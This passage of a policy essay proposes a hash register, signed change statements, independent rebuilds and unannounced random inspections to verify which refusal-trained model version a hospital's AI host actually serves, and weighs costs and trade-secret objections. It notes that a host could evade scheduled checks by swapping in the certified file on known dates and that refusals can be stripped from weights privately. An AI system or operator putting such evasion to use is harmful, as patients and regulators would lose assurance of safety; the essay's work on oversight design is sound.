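Since 2022, US law has allowed makers of AI medical devices to include a "predetermined change control plan" for improving a device after approval in their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

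A could submit a similar plan for its refusal training. The plan might allow A to add examples at any time, as long as each new version refused at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests and no more than 3% of harmless ones. A regulator would not then have to approve every edit.

But a medical device's maker is responsible for the finished product, while A has no control over B or C. A device also has a stated purpose, such as finding strokes on brain scans, so the FDA knows what to test. A general-purpose model has far too many uses for regulators to choose tests that way. A change plan specifies which changes A may make but doesn't establish which version C runs.

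Voting machine certification comes closer to answering that last question. Under the US Election Assistance Commission's programme, a laboratory examines the software, builds it under controlled conditions and records hashes of the finished files. The manufacturer must give election officials a way to check that their machines contain the certified version.

The hospital needs much the same check, but it lacks the physical access to C's servers that election officials have to voting machines. Certified machines of the same version should also contain the same software, whereas one AI model can have dozens of legitimate quantized versions. People can read a voting machine's source code before certifying it, but they learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it.

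### Inspecting A, B and C

A regulator could combine the tools into one procedure. Current laws give it little power over B or C, but it could work through the hospital, by allowing it to buy only from hosts that agree to these checks:

1. Before the safety test, A gives the regulator the hashes of W0, W1 and the adapter. The laboratory hashes the copy of W1 it receives, confirms the match and tests that copy, using some requests that A hasn't seen.
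2. The regulator enters the hashes in a dated public register. It lists W1 as the current version and W0 as genuine but without the edit.
3. Each party that changes the model signs a statement. A covers the step from W0 to W1, and B covers the step from W1 to Q and adds Q's hash to the register. C declares which file it runs and every adapter, instruction and filter it adds. Anyone who makes another change has to declare it before using it.
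4. An independent laboratory merges the adapter into W0 again, repeats B's quantization and compares the results with W1 and Q. It then runs the safety test on Q.
5. The regulator checks C without warning. It sends new questions through the hospital's normal account and replays some saved conversations. Occasionally, inspectors visit the data centre and choose servers to examine.

If C uses secure hardware, the hospital's software can also check a hardware report before it sends any patient's question.

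The regulator needs to check often and at random. Suppose C uses a model made from W0 on one day in ten, and a check on any of those days would reveal it. Twelve checks on random days would have a 72% chance of catching C, and 29 checks would have a 95% chance. If C knew the dates of the checks, it could run Q on those days.

The procedure would also help the regulator work out who was responsible for a failure:

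| Finding | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| W0 plus the adapter doesn't produce W1 | A, including its merging tool and rounding |
| Q doesn't match the rebuild | B, including its record of the environment |
| Q matches the rebuild but refuses too few dangerous requests | B's recipe, if W1 passed the same test |
| Q passes, but C's answers don't fit Q | C |
| C's answers fit Q, but patients still get dangerous advice | The hospital's own instructions, or gaps in the safety test |

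If B was honest but its file failed the safety test, the regulator would tell B to use more bits or a different recipe, and the hospital would wait for a new version.

### Who pays

The computing would cost little, since a workstation can rebuild Q and a refusal test costs a few dollars even on slow secure hardware. Most of the money would pay people to write new questions, review server software and visit data centres.

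New York charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and Illinois also collects fees. Illinois developers also hire and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to keep their clients happy. To limit this, Illinois law bans financial interests between developers and their auditors, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result. A regulator could go further by collecting the audit fees itself and assigning the auditors.

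In the hospital example, it would make sense to charge C and the hospital for the checks on C, since both choose to offer the service. A should pay for testing an edit it advertises. B may be a volunteer who earns nothing from Q.

### Objections

Companies may object that inspections would expose trade secrets. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, but a rebuild requires access to them, and an inspector has to read C's instructions and filters. Illinois deals with a similar problem by letting developers require auditors to work on the premises, keep information confidential and follow limits on notes and copies. Developers may also redact published reports to protect trade secrets. A regulator that adopted these rules should not allow anyone to redact the hash, because without it the report would not identify the model.

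Even a hash can reveal something commercially sensitive. If C's hash matched a file on Hugging Face, competitors would learn that C's expensive service runs a free model. The regulator could show C's entry only to customers, who have a good reason to know.

Small publishers have a stronger complaint, because B might stop publishing if it had to complete long forms and pay for a rebuild. Users might then turn to anonymous publishers who ignore the rules. It would be better to let B publish freely and require C to use a file with a complete record when it serves hospitals. C could then pay for the rebuild or quantize W1 itself. llama.cpp could also write most of B's manifest automatically. Three repackagers account for over a fifth of downloads of recent models, so persuading them to publish manifests would cover many users.

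This procedure does not affect people who alter weights and run them privately. Someone who wants a model without refusals can download W0, or remove the refusals from W1, without any inspector seeing it. Regulators concerned about this need to act before release, such as by asking developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data or to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models.

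The inspections are for people who rely on someone else's promise. A patient using the hospital's service, for example, has not chosen to remove the refusals and has no practical way to find out whether C has removed them. Private users who want the edit could also benefit from the register by hashing their own copy and looking up the result.
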